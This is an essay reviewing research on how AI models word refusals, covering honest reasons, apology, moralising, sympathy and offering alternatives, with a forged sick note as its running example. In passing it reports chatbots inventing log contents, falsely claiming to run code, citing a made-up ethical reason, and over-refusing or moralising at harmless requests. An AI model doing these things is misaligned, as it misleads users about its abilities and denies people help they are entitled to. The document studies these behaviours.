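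"Can't" can honestly refer to a rule. A pharmacist who "can't" sell a drug without a prescription is physically able to hand it over, but customers understand that a rule prevents it. An assistant's "I can't help with that" may be just as innocent. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an OpenAI rule that recommended this sentence and described it as a "statement of inability". The same paper shows Claude 3.7 declining to write a phishing message with the words "I cannot and will not", which claim both inability and unwillingness. But unlike the pharmacist, an assistant often does lack an ability, and its users are frequently unsure which ones it lacks. An assistant that has decided against something is therefore less likely to be misunderstood if it says "I won't" and keeps "I can't" for real limits.

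Assistants have also made the opposite mistake. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The chatbot had no internet connection, but many users gave it web links to read. In one case it refused to collect data from a website, saying this was "unethical and against the policies of OpenAI". The user got a moral objection to an ordinary programming task instead of the relevant fact, that the chatbot couldn't go online. O'Brien and colleagues gave this as one example and did not count how often it happened.

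Their logs also suggest that telling users accurately what a chatbot can't do may stop them from asking for it again. When users asked for images, which the chatbot couldn't make, 63% of the conversations contained an explicit refusal, and no user made the same kind of request in a second conversation. When users expected it to read web pages, only 25% of the conversations contained an explicit refusal, and 18% of users came back with another such request. (The researchers identified users by internet address, which is only approximate.) However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that the users who wanted images may have left, and some of the chatbot's other replies to web page requests were written as if it had read the page, which would have encouraged people to try again.

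Honesty is harder to judge when a model gives an ethical reason, because the reason may not have produced the refusal. Pattison and colleagues describe models' refusals to help break bad rules as "decoupled" from their ability to reason about those rules. A model may have learned to refuse a whole class of requests and add a plausible justification afterwards.

Developers can't easily check what caused a particular refusal, but they can ask whether the answer would change if the stated obstacle disappeared. The assistant should refuse to forge the note even if it had access to the user's medical records, so missing records are not the reason. It could write the note if a doctor had examined the user and the clinic had asked for help drafting its own note, so the absence of a doctor's judgement is a genuine reason. The same test would have shown that the chatbot that called web scraping unethical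 gave the wrong reason, because it had no internet access and couldn't have scraped websites even without the ethical objection.

### Reasons the user can dispute

A user can argue with any reason. Kitzinger and Frith observe that "not ready" may work well as an excuse because it is too vague to refute. If the reason is a specific obstacle, the other person may try to remove it, as the host with the spare room did. Fang and Zhao's students seem to have understood the advantage of vagueness. The 63 who gave a reason every time gave 89 vague ones, 79 of them to teachers and bosses, to whom a detailed reason would be most awkward to defend.

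Users may argue with a refusal even when the chatbot really can't do what they ask. O'Brien and colleagues describe a user who wanted the result of some code, was told the chatbot couldn't provide it, and replied, "You are able to give the output just give it". The chatbot then claimed, wrongly, that it could run a simulation. Another user repeatedly asked to see a log file that the chatbot had no access to, and eventually received made-up contents. Users who get something by insisting have good reason to doubt the chatbot the next time it says it can't do something.

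Despite these cases, the experiments suggest that giving no reason at all would leave users less satisfied. Bare refusals clearly did so in Zheng and colleagues' study and, when refusals were rare, in Nahar and colleagues'. It is unknown whether withholding the reason would prevent arguments. Pasch left out conversations with more than one question, partly to avoid attempts to get round a refusal, so the study can't show whether longer refusals led to more such attempts. A user who gets no reason can still argue, but has to guess at the objection. Some will guess wrong, and a person with a legitimate purpose may never learn which missing fact would have changed the answer.

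The choice of reason probably matters more than its length. A reason based on a minor detail is the easiest to get round. If the assistant says it won't write the note because it would carry a doctor's signature, the user can ask for one without a signature and add it later. "Forgery is illegal" raises questions about local law that the assistant may not be able to answer, and "you weren't really ill" is an accusation it can't support. The reason should be whatever makes every version of the request unacceptable, so that if the user refutes it, the assistant should change its decision. One sentence is usually enough, because each further argument gives the user another point to contest, and the user is likely to reply to the weakest.

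### A reason for the forged note

For the user who missed a shift, an honest refusal with a reason could be, "I won't write this because your employer would rely on it as a real doctor's note."

The sentence uses "won't", which doesn't imply that the assistant lacks the skill. It gives an ethical reason based on what the note would do, without commenting on the user's character or questioning whether the user had flu. A user who replies "But I really was ill" may be telling the truth, but the reason still holds because the note would present the illness as confirmed by a doctor. It also holds if the signature is left blank or the clinic's name is changed. If the user says that the boss doesn't mind, the boss can excuse the absence without a note.

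If the user replies that a doctor did examine them, the assistant can't verify this, but it should not keep saying that no doctor was involved. It still shouldn't write a note in the doctor's name, but the honest reason is now that only the doctor or the clinic can confirm what happened at the appointment.

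## Apology, sympathy and moral comment

Apologies, sympathy and moral comments don't change what an assistant declines, so a developer can choose them for their effect on the user. There is less evidence about that effect than about the effect of giving reasons for a refusal. Most of it comes from research on health advice, robots and how people refuse each other.

### Reactance and perceived paternalism

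Reactance is the urge to resist when people feel that someone is restricting their freedom. A smoker who reads that they must quit may ignore the message or light another cigarette in defiance. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports a meta-analysis by Ma, Ebesu and Dillard that combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. Words such as "must" and "have to" made people feel that a message threatened their freedom, and people who felt threatened became angry and thought of objections. The angrier and more critical they were, the less the message persuaded them, although this last link was fairly weak. Results varied widely between studies, and adding more forceful words did not predictably make the reaction stronger.

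Researchers usually measure reactance with questionnaires. They ask how much people agree that a message made them angry, irritated or annoyed, and that it threatened their freedom to choose or tried to pressure them. Some studies measure critical thoughts instead of anger. According to Petrova, reactance predicted the outcome equally strongly with either measure.

Perceived paternalism is a user's sense that the assistant is overriding their judgement for their own good. It often accompanies reactance, but each can occur alone. A user who can't get a forged doctor's note may be furious but still understand that the refusal protects the employer. Another may calmly find a reply patronising and feel no urge to resist it.

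The theory gives developers more reason to worry about moral comments than about the refusal itself. If an assistant declines to forge a note, the user can still write one. But if it adds "you should be honest with your employer", it is telling the user how to behave, as forceful health messages do. People who rely heavily on an assistant may still experience a plain refusal as a restriction.

No published study appears to have measured reactance or perceived paternalism after a chatbot refused a request. Zheng and colleagues asked whether refusals left people frustrated or disturbed, which is close to the anger part of reactance, but they did not ask about freedom or about being patronised. Researchers who call refusals paternalistic are therefore interpreting low ratings or lost votes.

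### Direct and polite advice

The closest experiment tested feedback, not refusals. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, had 158 people in the United States talk briefly to a chatbot while imagining that they were about to go against good advice. In one scenario, the participant had high blood pressure and was planning a large fast-food meal. In another, they had resolved to cut their emissions but meant to fly. Each participant took part in one scenario that mainly affected themselves and one that affected society. GPT-4o then tried to correct them in one of three styles:

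- *Direct.* "You should not buy a new larger television", followed by an equally blunt instruction to save the money.
- *Polite.* "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal…"
- *Verbal leakage.* The chatbot seems to let a criticism slip and then corrects itself, with an "um" or an "I mean".

Participants rated each message from 1 to 7 and described how it had affected their plans. A researcher who did not know which style they had seen sorted the answers.

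| Outcome | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Plans unaffected | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Would follow the advice | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Polite wording made participants feel less angry and less threatened than either of the other styles, and it was the most persuasive. Even so, the average participant disagreed that the direct chatbot had made them angry. A minority reacted much more strongly. One said, "I don't want a technological parent", and wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct".

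People found the polite chatbot dull. They called it "bland" and "generic", and one expected to forget what it had said. Cox and colleagues worry that people will stop using a boring chatbot, which is a reasonable concern for a health coach that has to motivate someone for months. Dullness matters much less in a refusal, which the user only has to understand.

Some participants found even the polite chatbot patronising, apparently because it gave advice they had not asked for. One said it sounded like a parent, and another objected that it spoke as if "I hadn't thought of that before".

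The scores don't apply directly to refusals, because the chatbot withheld nothing and participants could carry on with the imaginary pizza. Cox and colleagues also told the direct chatbot that it need not give reasons, while the other two could explain themselves, so reasons may account for part of the polite style's advantage. The published margins of error suggest that the analysis treated each person's two ratings as if they came from different people, which would make the results look more certain than they are. However, the differences in anger and threat are probably large enough to survive a stricter test.

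The most effective polite phrases may also be unsuitable for a refusal. "I respect your choice" is sensible when someone is choosing dinner, but an assistant that declines to forge a document should not say it respects the choice to forge one. The experiment's main lesson for developers is to leave out "you should" and "you should not".

### Apologetic openings and moral endings

Chatbot refusals often contain the kind of instruction that annoyed those participants. In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) studied how chatbots regulate moral values when they refuse "unsafe" requests. Zappavigna used corpus-based discourse analysis, the study of recurring patterns across a collection of texts. The analysis drew on systemic functional linguistics, a school that explains wording by its social function, and in particular on its system for classifying expressions of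 approval or disapproval.

The refusals tended to begin with an apology and then become more severe, judging the propriety of the views or behaviour behind the request. The chatbots reduced whole sets of values to stock phrases when they advised users about what was "important" and "not appropriate".

A refusal in a labelled dataset of chatbot replies on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, contains both phrases but no apology. A user had asked for an analysis of a named person's body. The chatbot replied that it had no information about the person, which was reason enough not to answer, but added that "it is not appropriate to discuss someone's physical appearance without their consent" and that it is important to treat others with respect. The user may have forgotten to paste in some measurements, in which case the reprimand was undeserved.

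The pattern Zappavigna describes is also inconsistent, because the apology suggests that the chatbot has let the user down and the next sentence suggests that the user has done something wrong. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models have almost stopped apologising, but they still condemn the request in most of their refusals, which is more likely to offend than an apology. Zappavigna analysed the wording of refusals and not users' reactions to it, so the study doesn't show how much users mind the moralising.

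### Whether to apologise

People often apologise when they turn someone down. For *When Saying Sorry May Not Help*, Freedman, Burgoon and colleagues (2017) asked 1,096 people to write "a good way of saying no" to someone called Taylor, who wanted to join a lunch group, go on a date, become a friend or keep sharing a flat. The word "sorry" or "apology" appeared in 39% of the answers. Raters then imagined being Taylor and scored how hurt they would feel.

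Rejections with an apology scored about a third of a standard deviation higher for hurtfulness overall. The difference was clear in the lunch group and flat scenarios, uncertain in the new friend scenario and absent in the date scenario. The apologies may not have caused the hurt, because people who apologised may have written harsher rejections in other ways. Freedman and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which 355 people were rejected face to face, some with an apology and some without. Those who received an apology behaved more aggressively afterwards. In a last study, with 426 people, an apology made participants feel more obliged to express forgiveness but did not make them more forgiving.

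*Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion* offers an explanation that resembles reactance. The normal answer to an apology is something like "that's okay", so an apology presses people to forgive before they feel ready, which can reduce their sense of control.

This explanation probably applies only weakly to an assistant. Taylor's colleagues were refusing to spend time with Taylor, whereas an assistant refuses a task, and hardly any users feel obliged to comfort an assistant. The research gives more reason to doubt that apologies help than to believe that they do harm. It is consistent with the Dutch experiments on bad-news letters, in which giving reasons improved readers' opinions and other kinds of politeness did not.

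A stronger objection to apologising is that a chatbot may have no remorse to express. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz say that people apologise to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust. They doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can do any of this, and think chatbots produce apologies because people do. Even if chatbots can do these things, an assistant that was right to decline has nothing to be remorseful about, and "I'm sorry, but I can't" may suggest that the refusal was a mistake or a fault that another attempt could fix.

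Saying "sorry" doesn't always mean admitting fault. People say it when a stranger is bereaved, and many users presumably take a chatbot's "sorry" as ordinary manners. An assistant that has inconvenienced someone with a legitimate request loses little by acknowledging the inconvenience. However, Cox and colleagues review research in which people sometimes found polite robots insincere.

It makes sense to decide whether the assistant should apologize by who is at fault. If it has refused a harmless request by mistake, a short apology is accurate, and the help should follow immediately. If the refusal is correct, the assistant can leave the apology out. No study seems to have compared the same chatbot refusal with and without "I'm sorry", so developers who prefer to keep the phrase for minor refusals are not going against any direct evidence.

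### Matching the tone to the request

A refusal can also be too gentle. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, argue that a robot's refusal should threaten the listener's face (their public self-image) in proportion to how wrong the request is. A harsh refusal of a slightly wrong request makes the robot unpleasant, and a very polite refusal of a seriously immoral one may imply approval.

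In the experiment, 58 people watched videos of a robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot replied with either a gentle question, "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or a harsh rebuke, "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw both kinds of reply to both requests.

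The clearest result was that people disliked a rebuke for a minor offence. They found it much too harsh as a reply to the request for a hint, and it was the only combination that clearly made the robot less likeable. When the robot answered the wallet request with the gentle question, participants found it too polite, and there was weak evidence that they thought it not harsh enough, but they liked the robot no less. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure to err on the gentle side. (Participants had already found the robot too polite while it was explaining the rules, so the politeness ratings need some caution.)

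The experiment also gives little support to the worry about implied approval. The robot's reply hardly affected participants' views of how wrong the request was or whether it was permissible for the robot to obey. Those views depended on the request itself, and participants already knew that going through someone's wallet is wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the reply made little difference because neither version implied that the robot was willing to help.

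These participants watched someone else receive the rebuke, and a person who received it directly might judge it more severely. The gentle reply also contains no explicit refusal. A user who reads "Are you sure you should be asking me this?" in a chat can type "yes" and wait for the answer, so an assistant should soften its tone without making its decision less clear. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, also start from the view that people expect a robot's response to be proportionate. Cox and colleagues summarize this work as showing that people generally preferred robots to refuse directly and formally rather than indirectly and informally. A plain "I won't do that", without a joke, a hint or a scolding, fits that preference.

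### The case for disapproval

Jackson and colleagues also argue that a robot that objects on moral grounds may strengthen a good norm, because people learn norms partly from those around them and robots can be persuasive. They suggest that the objection may be worth giving even when the robot has a simpler excuse, such as being physically unable to comply, because the excuse alone could seem to condone the request.

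This influence could be considerable for an assistant with many millions of users, but the assistant would spread mistaken judgements as widely as sound ones. An assistant sees only a few lines of text and often doesn't know why somebody is asking. The argument also depends on people accepting the moral comment, but research on reactance suggests that some will look for objections to it instead.

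Li and colleagues want models to draw clear boundaries and avoid endorsing harmful intentions, but without "moral condescension toward the user". Softening a refusal shows respect for users, most of whom mean no harm, and it may prevent some arguments. But it is badly out of place when someone asks for help to injure a named person. An assistant that replied "I completely understand, and I'm so sorry I can't help" would show more concern for the user's disappointment than for the intended victim.

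In such a case, the reason for refusing can also express disapproval. "I won't help you hurt her" makes the assistant's position clear, and adding that violence is wrong tells the user nothing new. For less serious requests, the assistant can also describe the harm without judging the user's conduct, and the description should be more neutral when the harm is milder. An ethical reason will still irritate some people, though the Chatbot Arena votes suggest that users dislike being denied help more than they dislike moral language.

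### Sympathy that assumes a disorder

Sympathy can amount to judgement, although it seems a safer addition to a refusal. Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested that the user who asked where to stab someone see a mental health professional. Li and colleagues give a second example, in which a user asked for chatrooms that distribute child sexual abuse material. Claude Opus 4.6 declined and then gave the number of a confidential helpline, for use "if you're struggling with attraction to children".

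The "if" makes the remark sound tentative, but the assistant would have no reason to mention the helpline unless it thought the description might fit the user. Li and colleagues predict, but have not tested, that users who feel condemned by such sympathy may dispute the refusal.

In this example there is a good argument for causing offence. Some of the people who send such a message need exactly that helpline, and if one of them calls it, a child may be safer. A developer can reasonably decide that this outweighs the insult to a journalist or a content moderator who asked for professional reasons. The same reasoning fails for ordinary misconduct. If an assistant answers a request for a forged sick note by suggesting help with anxiety, it insults most of the people who receive the suggestion and protects nobody. (Users who are in a crisis need a different kind of reply.)

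*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) also found that empathic language could make people suspicious of a chatbot's intentions when it seemed simply to replace substantive help. One participant felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration without dealing with the problem behind it. Sympathy in a refusal is especially likely to raise this suspicion because the user isn't getting the help they asked for. Almost all participants also told chatbots more when they perceived empathy, in some cases about grief or trauma. A warm refusal might therefore lead a user to share private details without getting anything in return.

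The safest rule is to sympathise only with what the user has mentioned. "That sounds like a long night" is a fair response to someone who has described being ill all night. "You must be under a lot of pressure" is a guess about a stranger, and if it is wrong, the user has one more thing to correct.

### Rewriting a moralising refusal

An assistant that combined all these habits might refuse the request for a forged doctor's note like this: "I'm so sorry, but I can't help with this. Forging a doctor's note is dishonest and not appropriate. It's important to take responsibility for your absences. If you're finding it hard to cope with work, you should consider speaking to a counsellor."

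A rewrite could keep only the refusal and its reason: "I won't write this, because your employer would rely on it as a real doctor's note."

Both replies decline the whole note. The revised reply drops the apology because the assistant was right to refuse and shouldn't suggest otherwise. It drops the remark about responsibility because the remark assumed that the user had no good excuse for missing the shift, which the assistant doesn't know. It also drops the mention of a counsellor, since nothing in the request suggested that the user was failing to cope. "Dishonest" accurately described the forgery, but the new reason already explains who would be deceived and how, so the user can reach that judgement without the word.

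Some users will find the short version cold. A developer could add a sentence that acknowledges the user's freedom, such as "How you explain the absence is up to you." Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found a direct request less threatening, and complied with it more often, when it ended with a reminder that they were free to choose. However, the experiment tested requests, and the same reminder might sound indifferent after a refusal.

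Sympathy is a better way to add warmth if the user has mentioned something to sympathize with. If the user had written that they were sick all night and that their boss now wants proof, the assistant could add to the short version, "Being sick all night and then having to prove it sounds miserable." This takes the user's account at face value, which is safe even if the account is untrue, because the assistant still declines to write the note.

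## Proposing something else

Giving an honest reason for a refusal doesn't solve the user's problem. The user who wanted a forged doctor's note has still missed a shift and has nothing to show the manager. People who decline a request often suggest an alternative, and most recent AI models do too.

Doctors often have to refuse requests for drugs that won't help. Researchers have compared the ways doctors do this and recorded whether patients objected, what the doctor finally prescribed and how patients rated the visit. Chatbot studies have mostly collected ratings, so the medical studies are a better guide to what offering an alternative can achieve.

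### Ruling out antibiotics

Antibiotics do nothing for a cold, but in earlier surveys between 48% and 65% of parents who took a child to the doctor expected to get them. In *Non-antibiotic treatment recommendations*, Stivers (2005) used conversation analysis to study video recordings of visits to 38 American paediatricians. In 309 of the visits, the doctor did not recommend antibiotics.

Doctors first recommended a treatment in 252 visits, such as "I'm gonna give her some cough medicine," and first recommended against one in 29, such as "She doesn't need any antibiotics." Parents resisted recommendations against treatment more often. One father, after the doctor ruled out antibiotics, explained at length that they had worked for a similar illness of his own. Other parents didn't argue for antibiotics. One mother, after hearing that her child wouldn't get any, asked about giving Tylenol, an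 over-the-counter painkiller. Stivers concludes that parents like her wanted something to do for the child and had so far heard only what not to do.

Stivers inferred from the parents' reactions that they treated a recommendation as sufficient if it said what to do, was specific, and didn't make the problem sound trivial. One doctor recommended medicine for a girl's stuffy nose, cough and fever without naming any. The mother asked, "just over the counter?", and accepted the plan only after the doctor had marked particular products for her. Another doctor proposed "just" a common cough syrup, and the mother objected that her daughter needed something a little stronger.

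A parent's resistance can change the doctor's decision. Earlier research had found that doctors who met resistance were more likely to think the parent expected antibiotics, and that doctors who thought so were more likely to prescribe them unnecessarily. *Parent resistance to physicians' treatment recommendations* (Stivers, 2005) describes how parents can negotiate without arguing, just by withholding their agreement, since doctors normally wait for it before moving on.

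The paper on recommendations doesn't report how often parents resisted each kind of recommendation, so the size of the difference is unknown. Doctors were also more likely to rule out antibiotics when a parent had hinted at wanting them, and such parents would probably have resisted any plan without them. Parents may also push less in other countries. *Understanding the influence of parent-clinician communication on antibiotic prescribing for children*, an analysis of 56 recorded consultations in southern England, found that parents rarely seemed to expect antibiotics, and that the few who did usually left without them.

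In 2015, Mangione-Smith, Zhou and colleagues measured the same contrast in *Communication Practices and Antibiotic Use for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections in Children*. They surveyed parents in the Seattle area immediately after visits to 28 doctors and other clinicians. Parents reported whether they had heard what they could do to make the child feel better, and whether they had heard that antibiotics wouldn't help. The analysis covered 794 visits in which the clinician diagnosed a viral infection, and compared each group with parents who had heard neither kind of advice.

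| What parents remembered hearing | Risk of an antibiotic prescription | Chance of the highest rating for the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Only what would help | 52% lower | No clear difference |
| Only that antibiotics wouldn't help | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Both | 85% lower | 16% higher |

The combination did best on both measures. Parents who received antibiotics didn't rate their visits any higher than those who didn't. Mangione-Smith and colleagues suggest that advice on relieving symptoms may feel like a prescription, so parents don't leave with nothing.

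The 85% figure is imprecise, with a plausible range from 60% to 94%, because clinicians prescribed antibiotics in only 42 of the 794 visits. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since a clinician who has decided to prescribe antibiotics is unlikely to say that they won't help. The survey also relied on parents' memories, and when the researchers checked it against video recordings, they found that parents had reported only 60% of the occasions on which a clinician ruled out antibiotics. Reversed cause is less of a concern for the link with higher ratings, but that link is small and only just statistically significant.

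### Which half comes first

Stivers advises doctors to recommend a specific treatment before ruling out antibiotics. This seems to conflict with putting an assistant's "no" first, but a doctor recommends a treatment after the diagnosis whether or not the parent has mentioned antibiotics, whereas the user has asked outright for a doctor's note. If the assistant began by offering a message to the manager, it would seem to be dodging the question. Stivers also observes that ruling out antibiotics can be appropriate when parents have shown that they want them, because it answers their concern.

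In speech, a listener can object to a refusal before hearing the alternative. In one recording, a doctor ruled out antibiotics, and the sick boy complained before the doctor could say anything else. The doctor then claimed to have been about to discuss treatment. A chat user can't interrupt between two sentences and will usually see the alternative before replying.

There is little evidence on order. Mangione-Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which half of a recommendation parents had heard first, and training slides from the Illinois Department of Public Health teach a "negative/positive" recommendation, with the negative half first. An assistant probably only needs to offer the alternative soon after the refusal.

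### Declining an antidepressant

The parents in those studies mostly wanted relief for a child's symptoms, which a doctor could offer in another form. A substitute is harder to find when a patient names a particular drug. *Getting to "No"* (Paterniti and colleagues, 2010) examined what doctors do when a patient asks for an antidepressant. As Time reported, 18 middle-aged white women, trained to act as patients, made 298 visits to 152 doctors in California and New York State. The doctors had agreed to such visits but didn't know which patients were actors. Each actor complained of tiredness, insomnia, and wrist or back pain, and most asked for an antidepressant early in the appointment.

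The actors made 199 requests, and doctors refused 88 of them. The researchers could analyse 84 of the refusals:

- In 53 visits, the doctor worked from the patient's point of view. The doctor asked what lay behind the request ("Where did you see the ad?"), suggested a mental health professional, or offered a different diagnosis, such as a mild depression that might not need medication.
- In 26 visits, the doctor took a purely medical approach, prescribing a sleeping pill or ordering tests for physical causes such as anaemia.
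- In five visits, the doctor rejected the request and moved on to something else, such as the back pain.

The actors were significantly more satisfied with the first approach than with the others. The sleeping pill treated a symptom the patient had described, and the doctor supplied it immediately, but it satisfied the actors less than a question about an advertisement did. Even a concrete, immediate substitute can disappoint someone who wanted help with a different problem. The five outright rejections got the worst ratings, although five visits are too few to show much.

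The doctors chose their own approach, so the more satisfying refusals may have come from doctors who were better listeners in general. The patients were acting, so they lost nothing when they didn't get the drug. Some were playing people with major depression, for whom an antidepressant might have been appropriate, so a few of these refusals may have been wrong, even if they were polite.

The three studies also support some kinds of alternative more than others. *Media, messages, and medication*, a review, argues that doctors who refuse a drug "have to give something to get something", and describes three ways to do this: substituting another explanation or treatment, promising to reconsider if the patient doesn't improve, or arranging to stay in touch. Substitution covers both the referral the actors liked and the sleeping pill they didn't. A promise to reconsider made no clear difference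 to prescribing or ratings in Mangione-Smith and colleagues' study, though an earlier study they cite found that it pleased parents who came expecting antibiotics.

Patients' reactions to a refusal also depend on what they asked for. Psychiatric News (2017) describes research in which refusing antibiotics or imaging tests was not associated with lower satisfaction, unlike refusing some other requests. Joseph Ross, an editor of the journal that published the research, credited efforts to prepare doctors for those two requests. If he is right, developers might get similar results by preparing an assistant for the requests it will often have to decline. But patients may also have grown used to hearing that they don't need antibiotics.

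### Steering the request

Customer service staff can sometimes avoid refusing altogether. *Managing nongranting of customers' requests in commercial service encounters* (Lee, 2011) is a conversation-analytic study of calls to an airline. When a customer seemed to want something the airline couldn't provide, agents could shape the customer's expectations while the request was still taking form, so that the customer asked for something the airline could provide. For example, an agent who knows that the morning flights are full might ask whether the afternoon or the evening would be better.

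The method depends on the request developing over several turns. A chat user typically sends the whole request at once, so the assistant has no chance to guide it. The closest a developer can come to guiding requests is to tell users in advance what the product does, for example on its opening screen.

Steering is also less open than an explicit refusal. The airline's customer may never learn that there was a morning flight, which hardly matters if it was full. But an assistant that quietly turned a request for a doctor's note into a request for a letter to the manager would hide a decision that the user might want to dispute. The assistant should say that it won't write the note and then propose the letter.

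The airline agents and the more successful doctors both found out more about what the person needed. An assistant can do this by asking a question, if the answer will affect what it does. For example, asking "Has your manager asked for a doctor's note, or just for an explanation?" would help it choose an alternative.

### Four styles of chatbot refusal

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, tested offering alternatives in chatbot refusals. In two studies, participants rated refusals in four styles. One study covered requests that a model couldn't fulfil for technical reasons, and the other covered requests that social policies prevented it from fulfilling. *Beyond Compliance*, by Qin and colleagues, later adapted three of these styles for creative writers, and its versions illustrate how the styles differ.

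| Style | What the chatbot adds to the refusal | Wording in the later adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" |
| Factual | An explanation of what an AI is unable to do | "As an AI, I do not possess the creative capabilities…" |
| Opinionated | A judgement that the request is inappropriate | "It is inappropriate to rely on AI for this…" |
| Diverting | Something else the user could do | "Instead, please consider the following activities" |

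Participants found the baseline significantly more frustrating and significantly less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. Wester and colleagues found the same weakness in bare refusals made for technical reasons and in those made for policy reasons.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a refusal with related information satisfied people about as well as one with a reason, but they found it less transparent and less appropriate, so an alternative doesn't replace a reason. Neither experiment tested a refusal with both, so it isn't clear how much adding one would help when the other is already there.

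Both experiments also measured opinions of a reply but didn't show whether people took up the alternative, which would be a better test of whether it was useful to them.

### When writers want an alternative

The same kind of alternative can be welcome for one task and irritating for another. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin and colleagues asked 22 creative writers to bring three requests each, based on their own unfinished work, with one request for planning, one for drafting and one for revising. They instructed GPT-4o to refuse these harmless requests, hoping this would make the writers think about when to rely on AI. Each refusal gave a factual explanation and an opinionated one, then suggested three activities that didn't involve AI and described the benefits of each. Every writer saw at least 18 refusals, in tones ranging from romantic to scathing, and discussed them in sessions that usually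 lasted two to three hours.

The writers were most open to alternatives for tasks they considered creative, such as finding ideas. One valued a reminder to visit different places when working out how a character lived. Another had been ready to accept whatever changes the AI suggested, but after a refusal decided to look for other people's experiences first, to make the story more realistic. For technical tasks, such as looking up a fact or correcting grammar, they mostly just wanted the answer.

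How far along a writer was also mattered. One writer thought that a refusal at the beginning, when ideas are least clear, might make people give up. Another objected to refusals when they already knew how to do the task and wanted it done. Writers who valued working things out for themselves preferred unfamiliar activities with step-by-step instructions, while those who saw AI as a tool had little patience for anything beyond the essentials.

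An assistant that refused such requests in ordinary use would be over-refusing, and the writers knew that the refusals were part of a study. The sample was also small, and because every refusal contained both explanations and alternatives, the study can't isolate the effect of the alternatives. But it gives good reason to doubt that a developer could write one alternative for a whole category of requests. "Help with a story" covered an outline, a missing scene and a spelling check, and an alternative activity that suited one would have been useless for another.

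### Offered and delivered alternatives

An assistant can offer an alternative, as in "I can help you write to your manager", or provide it in the same reply by writing the message.

No experiment appears to have compared the two in chatbot refusals, but a study of unhappy shop customers offers a loose parallel. According to FIU College of Business, the marketing scholar Sinha and colleagues found that customers whose requests had been rejected preferred tangible compensation, such as a gift card or coupon, while those whom staff had ignored preferred a message. This suggests that friendly words alone may not satisfy someone who has just been refused, although a coupon makes up for a bad experience without solving the original problem.

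Providing the alternative right away, instead of offering to, means the user doesn't have to send another message to get it and can judge the help itself rather than a description of it. It also avoids offers that the assistant can't fulfil. For example, an assistant might offer to help with "documentation for your absence" and, after the user accepts, find that it must decline that too, so the user gets two refusals for one problem. An assistant that provides the alternative right away has to find out whether it can help before it says so.

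Offering an alternative is better than writing it out when the assistant doesn't know what the user needs. A full-length letter that misses the point wastes the user's time and may look like an attempt to change the subject. A one-sentence offer is also easier to decline and imposes less on the user than three unrequested paragraphs. A reasonable rule is to deliver the alternative if its purpose is clear and it takes only a few lines, and otherwise to make one specific offer.

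A response that offers either kind of alternative is still a refusal. Pattison and colleagues didn't count alternatives as help, and developers who measure helpfulness shouldn't either, particularly when the request is harmless. A user with a legitimate request needs what they asked for, and a well-written alternative may only make the over-refusal harder to notice.

### How alternatives fail

The most common failure is probably offering a generic alternative. "Is there anything else I can help with?" would fit any refusal, so it gives the user no information. A longer list can be just as generic. One writer in *Beyond Compliance* asked GPT-4o for three outlines connecting two story passages, one about a narrator caught in a glitching world and the other about a programmer. It suggested writing in a journal, visiting a café or park, and reading a short story. It explained the benefits of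 each activity, but none of them had anything to do with glitches or programmers. Stivers's vague doctor made a similar mistake and corrected it by naming products.

Other alternatives are specific but ignore why the user asked. The sleeping pill treated the actors' insomnia, but they had come to ask about depression. If a user says the manager has rejected an explanation and insists on medical evidence, another explanation to the manager is no use. The assistant should instead suggest asking a clinic whether it can still assess the illness and what it could confirm. The assistant can usually find the purpose in the user's words, and it should ask if several likely purposes call for different help.

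An alternative can also feel paternalistic when the assistant replaces the user's goal with one it presents as better for them. Li and colleagues found normative suggestions, which present the alternative as morally better, in 48% of Qwen3-32B's refusals and in 61% when the model reasoned first. Some of the writers found the opinionated explanations "scolding" and out of place coming from a tool, while others found them caring.

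An alternative sounds much less judgemental when the assistant doesn't compare it with the user's request. "You could ask your manager what they'll accept" proposes the same action as "it would be more responsible to talk to your manager", but only the second implies that the user was being irresponsible. The alternative should also serve something the user has said they want, except in an emergency, when an assistant may need to mention crisis services the user didn't ask about. If the assistant can't think of anything that serves the user's purpose without the harm, as when someone wants help hurting a particular person, it should stop after giving the reason rather than suggest something unrelated.

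### Three alternatives to the forged note

Suppose the assistant has already written, "I won't write this, because your employer would rely on it as a real doctor's note." It could continue in any of these ways, from best to worst:

1. *A delivered message.* "You could send your manager this: 'I missed my shift on [day] because [reason]. I didn't see a doctor, so I don't have a note. Is there something else you would accept?'"
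2. *A specific offer.* "I can help you work out what your employer accepts as proof of a short illness."
3. *A normative suggestion.* "Rather than forging a note, it would be better to be honest with your manager."

The message comes first because the user can send it immediately and it serves their likely purpose of settling the absence. It meets all three of Stivers's conditions: it says what to do, it is specific, and it treats the problem as worth solving. It leaves the reason blank because the assistant doesn't know whether the user had flu. If the assistant filled in the illness, it might replace a forged note with a false statement.

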